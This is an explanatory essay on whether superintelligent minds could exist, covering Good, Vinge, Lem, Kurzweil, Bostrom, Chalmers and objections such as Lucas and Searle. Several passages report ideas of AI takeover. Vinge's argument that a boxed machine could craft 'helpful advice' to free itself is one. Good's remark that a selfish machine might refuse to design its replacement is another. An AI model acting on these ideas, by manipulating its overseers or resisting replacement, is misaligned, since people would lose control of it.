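# Could minds far more intelligent than humans exist, and would they?

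## What it means for a mind to be far beyond ours

A superintelligence is a mind or system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. This definition follows the one in philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), which does not specify what such a mind would run on. Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) lists a digital computer, a network of computers and cultured brain tissue as candidates. Most current discussion concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Writers often link superintelligence to the idea that machines able to design better machines would set off a period of rapid improvement, which many of them call the "singularity".

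### Four questions

Arguments about superintelligence usually mix four questions. Is the idea of a mind far more intelligent than any human coherent? Do the laws of physics allow such a mind? Is one likely to come about? Would it be dangerous? Answering yes to any of the first three does not settle the next.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, revises the weights as evidence comes in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent can do better on average across all computable tasks when simpler tasks count for more. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, treats AIXI as the upper end of the scale of machine intelligence, which gives the idea of a mind at the top of that scale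 a precise mathematical meaning. But AIXI is incomputable: no computer of any size or speed can carry out the calculation, and engineers can at most approximate it from below. A sound definition therefore doesn't prove that such a mind can exist, though lesser minds might still be far above ours.

Even if physics allows minds far above ours, people may never build one. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every step of his argument that superintelligence will arrive. By defeaters he means anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision by us or our successors to prevent the research. Ignorance is another obstacle. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a sceptical draft book chapter, grants that an entity with superlative abilities of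 every kind is logically possible, but points out that nobody has any idea how to build it.

Even if superintelligence is likely, it is not necessarily dangerous. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that the argument from superintelligence to risk also assumes that superintelligence does not bring benevolence. Philosophers in the tradition of Kant have held that more rational beings better understand what is moral and are better able to act on it. If this is true of machines, superintelligence could pose little threat even if it were certain to arrive. If it is not, the size of the threat depends on what the machine aims at and what it is in a position to do.

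If the idea of a mind far beyond ours is incoherent, the other three questions no longer arise, but a low probability of such a mind doesn't remove the danger. Chalmers thinks even a small chance of an intelligence explosion is worth preparing for, because the possible outcomes range from a cure for all known diseases to the end of the human race.

### Intelligence, with consciousness left aside

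No definition of intelligence is generally accepted. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay for readers in the effective altruism movement, argues that Bostrom's book spends little space defining the term and moves between three quite different conceptions. The worry is serious because someone might show that machines will gain intelligence in one sense and then draw conclusions that hold only for another.

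A working definition of intelligence is how well a system performs across a wide range of cognitive tasks, judged by what it does. This resembles the formal measure developed by Hutter and Shane Legg, who also co-wrote the DeepMind report. Their measure is built on the same average over tasks that AIXI maximises. Chalmers similarly measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave.

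The definition assumes that we can compare the intelligence of different systems. Chalmers states this assumption and concedes that someone might reject it. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* largely rejects it. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have different cognitive capacities, each set good enough for the animal's way of life, and the chapter concludes that ranking intelligence on a single scale is a vast oversimplification. More capacity can even do harm if it uses energy or brings in information that takes longer to sift. This is a fair objection to ranking a bat against a caterpillar, but it has less force against the notion of superintelligence, since a system that beats people in virtually every domain would rank higher under almost any weighting of the domains. The objection is stronger against attempts to say *how much* more intelligent such a system would be.

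The definition deliberately leaves out consciousness. Bostrom's 1998 and 2014 definitions both leave open whether a superintelligence would have subjective experience, and in the 2014 book he explains that he is mainly concerned with the causes and consequences of superintelligence. Chalmers leaves consciousness out for the same reason. John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers disagrees, but he sets the dispute aside by stipulation, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had any inner life. A new weapon or vaccine, for example, would have the same effect on everyone else even if the machine that designed it were not conscious. The stipulation leaves some moral questions unanswered, such as whether switching off the machine could wrong it.

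### Human level, and far beyond it

Human-level AI is a machine about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use the common label artificial general intelligence (AGI) and set the level at the median human. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

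"Human-level" is a slightly misleading description of AGI. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since present models already surpass people in many respects and fall short mainly in generality. Superintelligence also requires generality, so AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, come nowhere near the definition, even though each is superhuman in its own domain.

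Proposals differ on how far a mind must surpass humans to "greatly exceed" them. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues propose comparing it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010. A superintelligence would have to reliably outperform such groups on virtually all tasks and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. If a group had 20,000 experts, the superintelligence would need to outperform 200,000 person-years of work within a year.

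The comparison limits humans to tools from 2010 because better tools make people more capable, so "better than humans" would otherwise be a moving target. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task. The old tools and a ten-year limit rule that out. The report also considers a different test, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. The report sets this test aside, partly because the bar might be a good deal higher and partly because the idea of "human obsolescence" can lead people to forget that humans would still have to put the machine to uses they care about.

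The mouse comparison and the contest measure different things. Chalmers compares two gaps, which assumes a scale that covers mice, people and whatever lies above them, and nobody has such a scale. His comparison does convey a difference in kind, since a mouse cannot do algebra at all, and neither can a million mice. The contest compares results. One could run it in principle, but each trial would take a decade and many experts, so in practice anyone applying it would have to use problems that research fields have already worked on for years.

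A system could also win the contest against human experts without being as far above us as we are above mice. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. A data centre full of machines, each no cleverer than a good engineer, might beat any research field on almost any problem if the machines ran fast and cooperated well. Chalmers would not count the system's speed as intelligence, because he treats the two as independent, and no single machine in it would be as far above us as we are above mice. A mind that far above the cleverest human would presumably beat the experts too, for the same reason that we beat the million mice. If so, the contest is the easier test, and evidence that machines will win it does not show that they will reach AI++.

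### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation across many very general domains. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in kind. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, compares these to a baker improving by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

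Speed is the easiest form to reason about, because it reduces to arithmetic. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human does a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. It does a thousand years of thinking in 8.8 hours, which agrees with Bostrom's statement, quoted in Milan (2024), *On the potential of superfast minds*, that such a mind could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. At ten thousand times human speed, a year of thought takes 53 minutes and a four-year doctorate takes an afternoon. Bostrom also imagines a mind at this speed watching a friend's dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for several hours. His figure is somewhat high, since a one-metre fall lasts 0.45 seconds, which would feel like an hour and a quarter.

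The factor of a million comes from hardware. An essay on Edge, a website that publishes scientists and philosophers, gives it as the speed advantage of an artificial neuron over a biological one, while the reading group's guide puts the components of digital minds at ten million times the speed of neurons. A whole mind might not gain as much speed, because imitating one neuron may take many operations. A fast mind would also have to wait for experiments that no simulation can replace, since these run in real time. Genewein and colleagues list this among the limits on any superintelligence. To a mind running at a million times human speed, a one-day laboratory test would seem to last about 2,700 years.

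Bostrom appears to have changed his mind about collective superintelligence. In 1998 he denied that companies or the scientific community could count as superintelligent, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he accepted that a large and capable enough collective would qualify, although no existing company or academic field came close. This change affects how likely superintelligence is, because reaching it through sheer numbers would not require any machine cleverer than a person.

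However, adding more minds only partly substitutes for making one mind faster. In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a bit sooner than one person at normal speed. Groups do best on tasks that can be split into parts, but their members lose time communicating. The guide concludes from this that a comparable fast mind could do anything a group can, at least as well. One possible exception is the variety of knowledge in a group, though a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

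Quality is the least clear of the three. Bostrom explains it by analogy with the differences between humans and other animals, and between people with and without a certain mental ability. By the same analogy, there may be abilities that no human has, and a mind with them could solve problems that we cannot solve in practice. It is hard to be more exact, because while "ten times faster" has a clear meaning, it is not obvious, according to the guide, how to multiply quality by a factor. Some critics doubt that there is any quality of intelligence above the human level.

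The three forms differ less in the long run than at first, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the other two. A form that cannot solve a problem directly might solve it by building another form.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, distinguished three uses of the word "singularity" in a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. The first, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is *accelerating change*, in which technology speeds up its own development, so that each period brings more change than the one before. The second, which comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, is an *event horizon*, a point past which we can't predict what happens because minds smarter than ours will shape it. The third, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, is an *intelligence explosion*,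 a rapid rise in intelligence as each generation of machines designs a better one.

The three ideas support one another in their modest versions but conflict in their strong ones. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. This forecast contradicts both the strong event-horizon view that nobody can predict anything beyond that arrival and the strong intelligence-explosion view that progress would by then be much faster than the old trend.

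In the strict mathematical sense, a quantity reaches a singularity when it becomes infinite within a finite time. Genewein and colleagues note that people now also use the word for growth that would never become infinite. Chalmers takes its core meaning to be an intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. None of these is part of the definition of superintelligence, and a mind far beyond ours could also arrive slowly, through a long series of ordinary improvements.

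## The singularity and the minds it was said to bring, 1958 to 2005

Writers on the singularity usually trace the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In a memoir titled *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life that come with it. These changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on.

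Ulam reported the remark in a single undated sentence, in his own words. Neither that sentence nor the passage around it mentions intelligent machines. The remark contains two of Yudkowsky's three meanings, accelerating change and a point at which familiar patterns stop, but not the intelligence explosion. It therefore implies nothing about minds more intelligent than ours, since faster technology could transform human life even if every engineer remained an ordinary human.

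### Good's argument and its missing premise

The idea that machines might outgrow us was already in circulation. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, supplied a mechanism. In an IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he said that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The version that most later writers quote comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In steps, it runs as follows:

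1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes every human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, which would amount to an intelligence explosion and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So people need never invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

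The first two steps establish only that the machine would be a better designer than we are. Step 3 also needs a better design to exist and to be within the machine's reach, and step 4 needs the same at every later stage. Good does not state this premise. Even a superhuman engineer could not build a steam engine more efficient than thermodynamics allows, and intelligence might have a limit of its own. An endless series of better designs would not guarantee an explosion either. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the gains would add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2. Whether an explosion occurs depends on how large the improvements are and how quickly they come, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff tried to calculate in 1985.

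Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling. He expected the hard part to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a human baby would cost many times more, but matching the baby Newton would add only a small percentage to that. He made a similar point in 1965 against the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no use in a machine with a man's intelligence when it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied, in a passage that Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, that such a machine could probably be ultraintelligent at double the cost.

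These are guesses about how near the next step is, and we can't infer much from them about how many steps there are. Good considered one possible cause of a ceiling: a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as firms and countries can. He thought there were better explanations for the limits of human brains. For example, a person with a much larger head would be top-heavy, a problem that a machine in a building would not have. Chalmers, who credits the basic argument to Good, included the missing premise in his own version in 2010.

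In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a collection of replies to Vernor Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson disputed the premise that better designers bring faster progress. He argued that people tend to make the easiest improvements first, so the task gets harder as the designer gets better. Computers had made engineers more productive for decades, yet chips had kept improving at the same rate because designing them had become harder too. This example shows that progress need not speed up, but the engineers' tools had improved while their brains stayed the same, and a machine that can redesign itself might be a different case.

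Good also wrote in 1962 that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement even if it could. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

Barrat points out that people who quote the 1965 argument often leave out the condition that the machine be docile. The condition is strange because it requires a docile machine before anyone knows how to control it. If we could ensure its docility in advance, we would already have much of that control, and without that assurance we would have little reason to trust the machine's instructions. Good had already written in 1959 that the explosion might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

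Good nevertheless opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", and that international competition would stop us from preventing a takeover by the machines. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy of the note. In 1962 Good guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that it would be built in the twentieth century. It was not built by either date. This counts against his estimate of how hard the machine would be to build, but not against his argument about what would happen once it exists.

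### Lem's silent machines

Good's machine can explain itself to us, but the Polish novelist and essayist Stanisław Lem doubted that a much greater mind could. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a book-length essay on the future of technology, he discussed machines that would amplify intelligence as engines amplify muscle, an idea he took from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Such a machine would be a black box to its users. They could test its answers by acting on them, but its reasoning might be too intricate for any human to check. Lem saw a danger in letting such a machine steer a society, because people would have to take its advice without being able to judge the reasons for it.

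In Lem's *Golem XIV*, a work of fiction published in parts in 1973 and 1981, the American military builds a series of ever more powerful computers to plan its strategy. One of them, Golem XIV, loses interest in strategy and lectures to scientists about human beings and about itself, though it has to narrow itself to speak to them at all. Golem says that minds lie on separate levels with gaps between them, so a mind cannot climb by small steps or make itself fully understood on the level below. A still more powerful machine, Honest Annie, avoids almost all contact with people, and Golem eventually falls silent too.

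Lem suggested that a greater mind might lose interest in us, a possibility missing from Good's choice between a docile machine and a dangerous one. Lem was writing fiction, though, which is not evidence that minds come in levels.

### Vinge's four routes

Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, applied von Neumann's word to Good's intelligence explosion. He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of minds more intelligent than ours in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He quoted Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann had only normal progress in mind. Vinge argued that without superhuman intelligence there would be a glut of new technology and then a halt.

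Vinge named four routes to minds more intelligent than humans. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might wake up together with their users. Individual users might become so closely linked to their computers that the two together count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself. The first three routes depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, mainly because of this trend. AI enthusiasts had made similar predictions for the previous thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

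The hardware trend only weakly supported such a narrow window, partly because nobody knew how much computing a brain does. Vinge reported on a 1992 workshop where most participants thought computers would take ten to forty years to match the brain's raw power. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more than people assume, so that computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a factor of a thousand takes 15 years and a factor of ten billion takes 50, so by the second minority's figure the hardware would not match the brain until about 2042. Vinge also expected the software to involve many false starts and to arrive only after the hardware had passed the brain.

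Vinge based his claim about prediction on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions on living animals, while humans can test them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such tests much faster still would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals, and that at that point "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to notice this, because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not imagine.

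Speed alone would give only what Vinge called weak superhumanity. A dog's mind that ran for a thousand years might never arrive at a single human insight, and a fast human mind might likewise never arrive at insights beyond the human level. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind, much like Bostrom's later notion of quality superintelligence. Vinge said it was hard to describe precisely, but he expected such minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem. Some of their components might be as capable as a human.

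Vinge thought that enhancing human intelligence, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably much easier than pure AI, because in humans evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Even in 1993, he thought, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He had also hoped that amplification would be safer, but gave up that idea because amplified individuals might form a sinister elite. He also thought a mind built from scratch might be gentler than one based on humans, who evolved a taste for deadly competition.

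Vinge thought Good's docile machine was a fantasy. He argued that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. If it thought a million times faster than the people confining it, it could spend years of its own time devising "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Strict built-in rules would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous models. He also expected competition to defeat any ban, because a ban would only ensure that somebody else built the machine first.

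All this depends on the singularity being possible, and in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge considered how it might fail to occur. He thought one plausible cause was that nobody would ever work out how to write the software. Ambitious automation projects would fail spectacularly, customers would stop wanting faster chips that they could not fully use, and manufacturers would slow down even without a physical barrier. He sketched three futures without a singularity: a return to the Cold War's nuclear standoff, a peaceful golden age with a smaller and richer population, and a long cycle of collapse and recovery, which he found much more plausible than the golden age. He still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

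### Kurzweil's merger

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil extended exponential trends in computing and dated the singularity to 2045. He expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He thought people would merge with machines rather than be surpassed by a separate race of them. Microscopic robots in the brain would connect neurons to computers, and human thinking would eventually become almost entirely non-biological. He predicted that after the singularity there would be no distinction between human and machine.

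Vinge had listed this merger as one route among four. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* places Kurzweil's book under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute. In a slow merger, the people making predictions would themselves become more than human. Vinge agreed in a 1998 message, *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"*, that "horizon" would be the better word for such a person. This would not apply to people who stayed as they were.

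It is less clear that the merged minds would still be us. Kurzweil estimated that the non-biological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. If so, the biological share of anyone's thinking would be minute, and calling the result human would mostly describe its origin. Vinge had asked in 1993 what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown so much could have with the mind it was at the start. Kurzweil's merger needs an answer to this question, because a successor that merely descends from us might treat unaltered people no better than a machine built from scratch would.

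### Predicting a mind smarter than one's own

In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's claim that our models fail at the singularity, and 13 did (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, 1998). Bostrom, one of the thirteen, objected that if we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it go well, because we could not tell what our actions now would lead to.

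Chess shows how a weaker mind can predict a stronger one. An amateur who plays the world champion cannot foresee all the champion's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the champion. The amateur can still predict with great confidence who will win, knowing only what the champion is trying to achieve and that the champion is better at achieving it.

Bostrom applied much the same reasoning to superintelligence. Advanced technology would give such a mind great power to make the world fit its values, so anyone who knew those values could roughly predict the world's future. He pictured a small number of possible futures, one for each set of values that the makers of the first superintelligence might plausibly hold, and each ending in the state that best satisfies those values. He also thought that some things were predictable in almost any of these futures, such as colonisation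 spreading through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

The reply shows that we may be able to predict an outcome even when we cannot follow a machine's reasoning, and it gives people a reason to care about a machine's aims before they build it. But the prediction is only as good as our knowledge of the goal. A champion who is trying to let a child win will lose, and an observer who doesn't know this will predict the wrong result. Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, so a forecast based on those values is no more reliable than the assumption that they made none. Even the wave of colonisation requires a mind that wants something from the rest of the universe, and Lem's Golem wants nothing from it.

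Even if we know a mind's goal, we may also be unable to predict what matters most to us, such as whether people would survive its pursuit of that goal. Similarly, someone who is sure that White will win a chess game still can't say which of White's pawns will survive. Chess has fixed rules and a short list of ways to win, whereas a mind acting in the world could reach its goal by means nobody had thought of. If two such minds with opposed goals were about equally strong, we might not be able to predict the winner either. Bostrom granted that it might be hard to compute which arrangement of matter best satisfies a given value, and that we might have no idea what living in the resulting world would be like.

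Vinge claimed that greater minds would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson disputed the analogy. Goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have general language and well-developed sciences of mind, so he saw little reason to think that a new concept could not be explained to us. Groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one member. Hanson's objection to the analogy is strong, but he assumes that humans can think any thought. He also leaves out the time that explaining would take. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, an hour spent explaining something to a person would last 114 years.

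Vinge softened his position during the exchange. On 7 September, Hanson wrote in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998) that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. In *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), posted nine days later, Vinge reduced his second claim to saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This is a claim about degree, compatible with forecasts like Bostrom's. It also fits Vinge's own practice better, since he had been describing strongly superhuman minds since 1993.

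### The minds each version predicts

Von Neumann's remark predicts nothing about minds. The later versions do, and they differ most over how the new minds would stand towards us.

| Version | Medium | Number | Relation to humans | How far we could understand them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Vast artificial neural circuitry at first, then whatever the machines devise | Ideally one | Servants and advisers if docile; in 1998 he expected them to take over | They could tell us how to control them, but we cannot guess how later ones will work |
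| Lem, in *Golem XIV* | Computers | A few, on separate levels | Mostly indifferent | In part, while they simplify themselves for us |
| Vinge | Computers, networks, people linked to computers, or improved brains | No fixed number, because minds could merge and divide | Never our tools; possibly our successors, possibly the end of us | Less than any earlier advance, though not nothing |
| Kurzweil | Brains joined to computers, with the computers doing more and more of the work | Many, growing out of individual people | Ourselves, enhanced | From the inside, by becoming one |

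The question of how many such minds would exist may have no definite answer. Good pointed out in 1962 that machines could communicate much faster than human committees, which rely on speech. If machines were linked tightly enough, whether they counted as one or several would be a matter of definition. Good wanted a single machine under United Nations control, because separate ones might come into conflict. But he thought that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would probably hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into one.

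## Minds in other media and the limits of physics, since 1961

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all assumed that a mind can exist in something other than living neurons. Philosophers disputed this, including J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that no machine could equal a human mind. That same year, the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum energy a computer must use to erase information, which helps show how far physics would allow a computer to surpass the brain.

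### Whether a mind needs neurons

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that mental states do not depend on any particular kind of matter. An octopus and a human can presumably both feel pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly, so pain cannot simply be a certain state of human neurons. Putnam proposed that a state is pain because of its role: injury causes it, and it makes the animal pull away and avoid the cause in future. Anything with such a state would feel pain, whatever it was made of. Philosophers call this idea *multiple realizability* and extend it to beliefs, plans and memories.

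The principle leaves open which media are good enough. Nobody can make a clock out of soup, and multiple realizability alone doesn't show that silicon is more like quartz than like soup. Chalmers offers an argument that does bear on this. To *emulate* a brain is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce the approximate patterns of its behaviour. The argument runs as follows:

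1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A machine in this sense is a complex system whose parts follow laws, both individually and in their interactions, as the parts of every other organ seem to do. Chalmers supports step 2 by claiming that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as we like, and so can emulate anything made of them. Step 3 is true almost by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries.

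Step 2 moves quickly from what a computer could simulate in principle to what people will be able to do. An atom-by-atom simulation would need an enormous computer, so a practical emulation has to leave out details that don't affect the brain's performance. Neuroscientists don't yet know how much can be left out. Carl Shulman cites a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom whose estimates suggest that emulation might be feasible by the middle of this century. He adds that good enough emulations could replace humans in almost any cognitive task, even if the emulations had no mental states.

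Emulating a brain would produce only human-level intelligence. Chalmers notes that beyond a certain level of accuracy, a more accurate emulation is no more intelligent. But emulated people could run on faster hardware or in large groups, and researchers could study and modify them far more easily than living brains.

### Gödel, the body and the Chinese room

Some critics of machine minds deny that a machine could be conscious or understand anything, while others deny that it could perform as well as a person. Only a limit on performance would rule out superintelligence, because superintelligence is defined by what a system can do.

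Lucas's objection concerns what machines can do. It relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, one can construct a true statement that the rules can never prove, because it amounts to "these rules do not prove this statement". Lucas treated a machine as a set of such rules and argued that a human can see that the statement is true. He concluded that for any machine, there is something a human can do that the machine can't.

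The human can see only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To know that the statement is true, the human would have to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody could simply see that a system complicated enough to imitate a person is consistent. Even if Lucas were right, humans would beat machines on only one kind of statement, which would hardly matter to a definition that requires superiority in *virtually* all domains.

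In 1994 the physicist Roger Penrose argued more broadly that human thought as a whole is beyond any computation, because the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If so, ordinary computers could never match us. But on Penrose's account the brain is still a physical mechanism, and as Chalmers replies, a superintelligent machine need not be a computer. Engineers could try to build a device that uses the same quantum processes. Penrose's argument would therefore limit which media could support such a mind, without showing that only neurons can.

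Genewein and colleagues describe the assumption that a computer can simulate every finite physical process as widely accepted but not undisputed, and name Penrose's proposal as an exception. They also list recent work by AI systems in mathematics, the subject on which Lucas and Penrose based their case. The list includes a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a batch of hundreds of manuscripts, many of them written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Some of the other results are only candidates. These results don't refute Lucas, because a proof in Lean stays inside a formal system, where Gödel's theorem allows a machine to work. But human mathematicians also do most of their work inside formal systems, so a machine could surpass them at nearly all of it even if Lucas were right about the rest.

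In 1972, Hubert Dreyfus also denied that machines could match human performance. He argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and on skills acquired by living in the world. People know how close to stand to a stranger, for example, without following any rule that a programmer could write down. This was a serious problem for the AI of his day, which consisted largely of explicit rules for handling symbols. But Chalmers notes that Dreyfus's view leaves room for other kinds of mechanical systems, such as networks of simple units that learn. Today's language models are such networks, and machines can also have bodies.

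In a more recent argument, which Genewein and colleagues discuss, Neil Lawrence gives the body a different role. Human speech is slow compared with the processing inside the brain. Lawrence argues that this bottleneck forces us to form deep models of the world and of one another so that a few words are enough. A machine that exchanges data at enormous speed doesn't face this pressure and might never develop these abstractions. Genewein and colleagues answer that AI models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions to some degree, but don't know whether this is enough. If it isn't, machines might remain weak at some tasks even with faster hardware.

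In 1980, John Searle used a thought experiment called the Chinese room to argue that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. Chinese speakers pass in questions, and the person matches the characters against the rules and passes out answers so good that the speakers think they are talking to someone fluent. The person understands none of the Chinese, and Searle argued that a computer running a program does no more than the person does.

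A common reply to Searle is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rules and notes. Chalmers likewise thinks that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the same understanding and consciousness. Whoever is right, Searle stipulates that the room answers every question well, so his argument sets no limit on performance.

Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that the brain is not a mechanical system. If a non-physical mind influences the brain in ways that nobody can emulate or create artificially, human-level AI may be impossible. He sees little evidence for this, but doesn't consider the matter settled because we know so little about consciousness.

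### The variety of possible minds

Minds in other media need not resemble ours. In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed that researchers map the "space of possible minds" by comparing what different systems can do and how their designs explain it. Yampolskiy (2014) reports in *The Universe of Minds* that Sloman expected many discontinuities in this space. Sloman doubted that minds form a smooth scale, and he also doubted that a single line separates things with minds from things without them.

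Yampolskiy treats a mind as a program that behaves intelligently when run. Every program is a string of binary digits, and so corresponds to a whole number. He gives a simple proof that there are infinitely many possible minds. He starts with a mind whose favourite number is N, copies it with the favourite number changed to N + 1, and repeats. In a second proof, he makes new minds by adding a delay of one nanosecond after every step of the program, then two nanoseconds, and so on.

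We learn little about superintelligence from these proofs. Minds that differ only in their favourite number are equally able, and the second proof produces an endless series of ever slower minds. Yampolskiy also reasons that human minds occupy only a tiny region of the space of possible minds. This suggests that other minds could be very strange, but the rest of the space need not contain anything better, because most programs do nothing useful. He further argues that no human could fully understand a mind with far more possible states than a human brain has. This holds if full understanding means being able to represent every state, but an engineer can understand how a memory chip works without memorising its contents.

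In the abstract, Yampolskiy's list has no largest mind, because the numbers never end. But a mind has to run on something physical, and he suggests that the largest possible mind may be whichever design reaches the physical limits of computation.

### What digital hardware adds

Even well short of those limits, digital computers have advantages over brains, and Genewein and colleagues list six. A digital mind can take in and send out information faster, as language models already do when they read several books in seconds. It can think faster, by running each step more quickly or doing more steps at once. Its working memory can be far larger, and present systems already memorise large parts of the internet. It can move to another computer, perhaps while it is running. It can make exact copies of itself, including everything it has learned. Finally, copies can pool what they learn by exchanging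 records of their experience, and identical copies can average the adjustments each makes to its network while learning.

Copying and pooling have no close human equivalent. Training a surgeon takes many years and produces one surgeon, while a trained program could be copied a thousand times as soon as there were machines to run the copies. Pooling has limits, though. Genewein and colleagues warn that a recording of someone else's decisions can leave out what a learner needs to know about cause and effect. They also mention that analogue devices might use less energy than digital ones, and that a digital machine has to convert signals whenever it senses or acts on the physical world.

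All six advantages grow as computers improve, whereas brains can't be scaled up in the same way. They apply most directly to two of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. Faster processing leads to speed superintelligence, while copying and pooling lead to collective superintelligence. A larger working memory might contribute to the third form, quality superintelligence, by letting a mind grasp ideas that are too big for ours, but none of the six advantages guarantees better thinking.

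### Heat, and what the brain computes

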